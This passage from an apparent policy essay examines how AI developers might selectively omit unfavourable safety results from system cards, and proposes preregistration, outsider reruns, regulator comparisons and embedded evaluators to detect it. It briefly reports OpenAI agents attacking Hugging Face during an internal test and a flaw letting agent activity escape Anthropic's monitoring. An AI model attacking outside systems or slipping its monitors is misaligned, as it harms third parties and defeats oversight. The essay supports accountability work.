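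Commercial secrecy is harder to limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a promise in one framework to share relevant evaluations publicly while protecting "commercially sensitive information". A bad safety result is commercially sensitive, so such wording could excuse almost any omission unless someone outside the company checks each use of it. Reed and colleagues took a sensible approach in their scoring, giving a company credit for a detail it had left out for security reasons if a third party vouched for it.

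### Listing evaluations before testing

A developer could publish a dated list of the evaluations it plans to run on its next model, then account for each one in the system card. Readers would then see if a planned test was missing. Gringras calls such advance registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and none of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues examined met their criterion for it.

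*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting AI evaluations, describes what such a plan might contain. It calls for a public, timestamped record, made before anyone builds the evaluation, of what the evaluation will measure, which kinds of task it will use, how much access testers will have to the model, and how tasks will be chosen or excluded. Detail matters here, as it did for the economists Brodeur and colleagues studied, whose registry entries did little good without a specific plan. Gringras rescored his data by searching answers for typical refusal phrases instead of having another AI model judge them. Relying on that method would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. A developer that registered the test but not the scoring method would be free to choose between those outcomes.

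*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows one way to plan tests for a model that does not yet exist. On 25 March 2026 the researchers registered their full protocol and a rule for choosing future models. Each had to be a mid-range conversational model from one of four named companies, released after that date. Six models later qualified. The researchers treated the first as the main test and the other five as follow-ups, so they could not pick whichever model gave the best result.

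Plans must also change when testers find mistakes or a model shows an unexpected ability. A developer can add tests as long as it labels and dates the additions. Gringras found that the questions he had registered as a test of sycophancy tested factual recall instead. He added a sycophancy test in a dated addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison, so readers can see what changed.

A dishonest developer could run a test in private first and list it only if the result was good. A public list cannot prevent this, but an auditor would find it in the company's records. A mandatory list might also lead developers to plan fewer tests that could produce awkward results, just as mandatory disclosure can discourage sellers from testing their products. Regulators could limit this by requiring a minimum set of tests, though developers could still avoid testing for any risk the set left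 out.

Finally, a list might reveal a company's plans to competitors. The developer could deposit it with a regulator or an independent archive, which would publish it on the day of the model's release. Readers need the list only to compare it with the system card, so the delay would not affect them.

### Rerunning omitted evaluations on released models

Outsiders can test a publicly available model without the developer's permission. They could run a standard set of safety tests on every major release and compare the results of the tests reported in the system card with the results of those left out. If, across many releases, they got worrying results on, say, 10% of the reported tests and 40% of the omitted ones, that would suggest that developers tend to omit the tests on which their models do badly.

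If mandatory disclosure revealed worse results on tests that developers had left out of their voluntary reports, this would not prove that they had already seen those results. A developer might have skipped a test because it expected to fail, or because it cared less about the risk and had done less to reduce it. The distinction hardly matters to a customer choosing a model, but only the developer's records can show that there was a result to withhold.

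Reruns can also correct the impression a published score gives, as the harder version of the virology test did for OpenAI's o3. Outsiders can rerun any test whose questions they can obtain, but many of the most important questions are private, and companies have good reason to keep dangerous ones private. A government institute could run these private tests and publish the scores.

Safeguards or later updates may make the released model differ from the version the developer tested. Outsiders would need access to a version without safeguards, or would have to limit their comparison to tests the developer ran on the released model.

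Some behaviour never appears in the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and hopes to work inside the companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing supports it, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Reruns can check a system card's claims about a released model but reveal little about what happened inside the company beforehand.

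Outsiders can report selectively too, especially if alarming findings bring them attention. They should register their tests and publish every result, or their work will have the same fault as the system cards they check.

### Comparing confidential reports with public ones

Officials at the EU's AI Office and in California could apply the method Peter Lurie and his colleagues used on the FDA's rejection letters. They would compare each finding in the confidential documents they receive with the system card for the same model.

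A difference between what a company publishes and what it gives regulators would not by itself be suspicious. For models that companies use internally, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and their co-authors recommend giving summaries to the public and more sensitive details to regulators or other trusted parties. They also suggest that companies publish some details after a short delay. They acknowledge that a summary can protect a company from public embarrassment but not from a regulator that objects to what it reads.

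To detect selection, officials would have to compare how often companies publish favourable and unfavourable findings. If companies shorten their public reports only to save space, they should omit both kinds about equally often. Unlike a rejection letter, an AI developer's confidential report contains both kinds, so officials could directly calculate the probability that each kind is published. They should compare findings on the same subject and at a similar level of detail, because companies have more reason to redact a test in which a model succeeded in designing a weapon than one in which it failed.

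Developers write both the mandatory and the voluntary disclosures, so they could leave a bad result out of both. The EU AI Office could catch some of these omissions by demanding the underlying records, but California's officials receive only summaries. In both places, the comparison might miss exploratory tests.

Companies might also become less frank with a regulator that planned to publish the comparison. Lurie's team reported only totals, which informed the public without disclosing the text of any letter. AI regulators could do the same, but there are so few developers that readers might guess which company a total described. Regulators could reduce that risk by combining several years of reports.

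### Embedded evaluators

A second paper led by Jacob Charnock, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), proposes giving independent evaluators inside AI companies access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who assess risks. Banks and nuclear plants in the United States already have resident inspectors.

METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. He found that changing a single setting could let an agent's activity escape monitoring, a flaw that an outsider without knowledge of the company's systems would probably not have found. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They asked for a fuller set of the agents'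 transcripts after finding gaps in the first one, and stayed six days instead of the planned two. They still could not question the model involved or examine some of the company's data directly.

What the public learns depends on the agreement between the developer and the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure: none, a statement that an assessment took place, a summary report, and a detailed report with evidence. They also describe an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates.

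The clause would give outsiders a count of unpublished reviews. Suppose evaluators carry out 20 reviews, and the developers publish 14, two of which describe serious problems, and block the other six. Without the count, readers would see serious problems in 14% of reviews (2 of 14). With it, they would know the true figure lay between 10% (2 of 20) and 40% (8 of 20). Registration gives readers of clinical trials the same kind of range. The count would also remove the doubt that protects silent sellers in Dye's model, because readers would know that the developer had something to disclose.

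Blocked findings would probably be worse than average, but a company might use the clause to protect a security secret, so readers could not assume that all six were bad. Charnock and colleagues see the clause as a way to encourage reluctant companies to take part. They prefer guarantees that a developer cannot block findings, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and redactions only for narrowly defined reasons.

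Agreements so far differ in what the company can remove. OpenAI required METR and Redwood Research to let it redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of their work. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees would have continuing access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). UA.News says that Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports and can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR may tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the decision.

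OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

The most serious objection is that all this is voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over which risks evaluators investigate and what they see. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may invite evaluators when it expects good news. A count of blocked reports would miss this selection, because the unfavourable assessment would never begin. Continuous access largely solves the problem for companies that grant it, but a company with more to hide can refuse. A law could require every large developer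 to grant access, as Illinois will require annual audits.

Evaluators may also be lenient with a company that pays them. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays for the work and that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose such ties, and suggest rotating staff and making them wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed.

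Readers can judge such ties only if they know about them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form to accompany any evaluation. The form records who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators also use it to state their assumptions and limitations and to justify their choices. The researchers scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 2023 to 2025, and found that 17 gave no information about how the evaluators were chosen or paid and 13 gave none about their access or resources. An audit card would help readers weigh a published report, but it would not reveal that other reports had gone unpublished.

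Companies worry that evaluators might carry secrets to a competitor or that a court might order evaluators to hand over their notes. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, limits on what evaluators can take away, and agreed procedures for court orders. These measures protect secrets but make evaluators somewhat less independent, because a company that controls an evaluator's laptop and notes can see what the evaluator is looking for.

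Neither of the first two assessments compared a system card with the developer's full test records. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to focus first on the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended. But they also think evaluators should be able to read documents including test results and unredacted versions of the developer's reports, which is most of what a complete file requires. An evaluator with that access could add three numbers to each quarterly report: how many safety tests the developer ran on its latest release, how many the system card omitted, and how many of those had worrying results.
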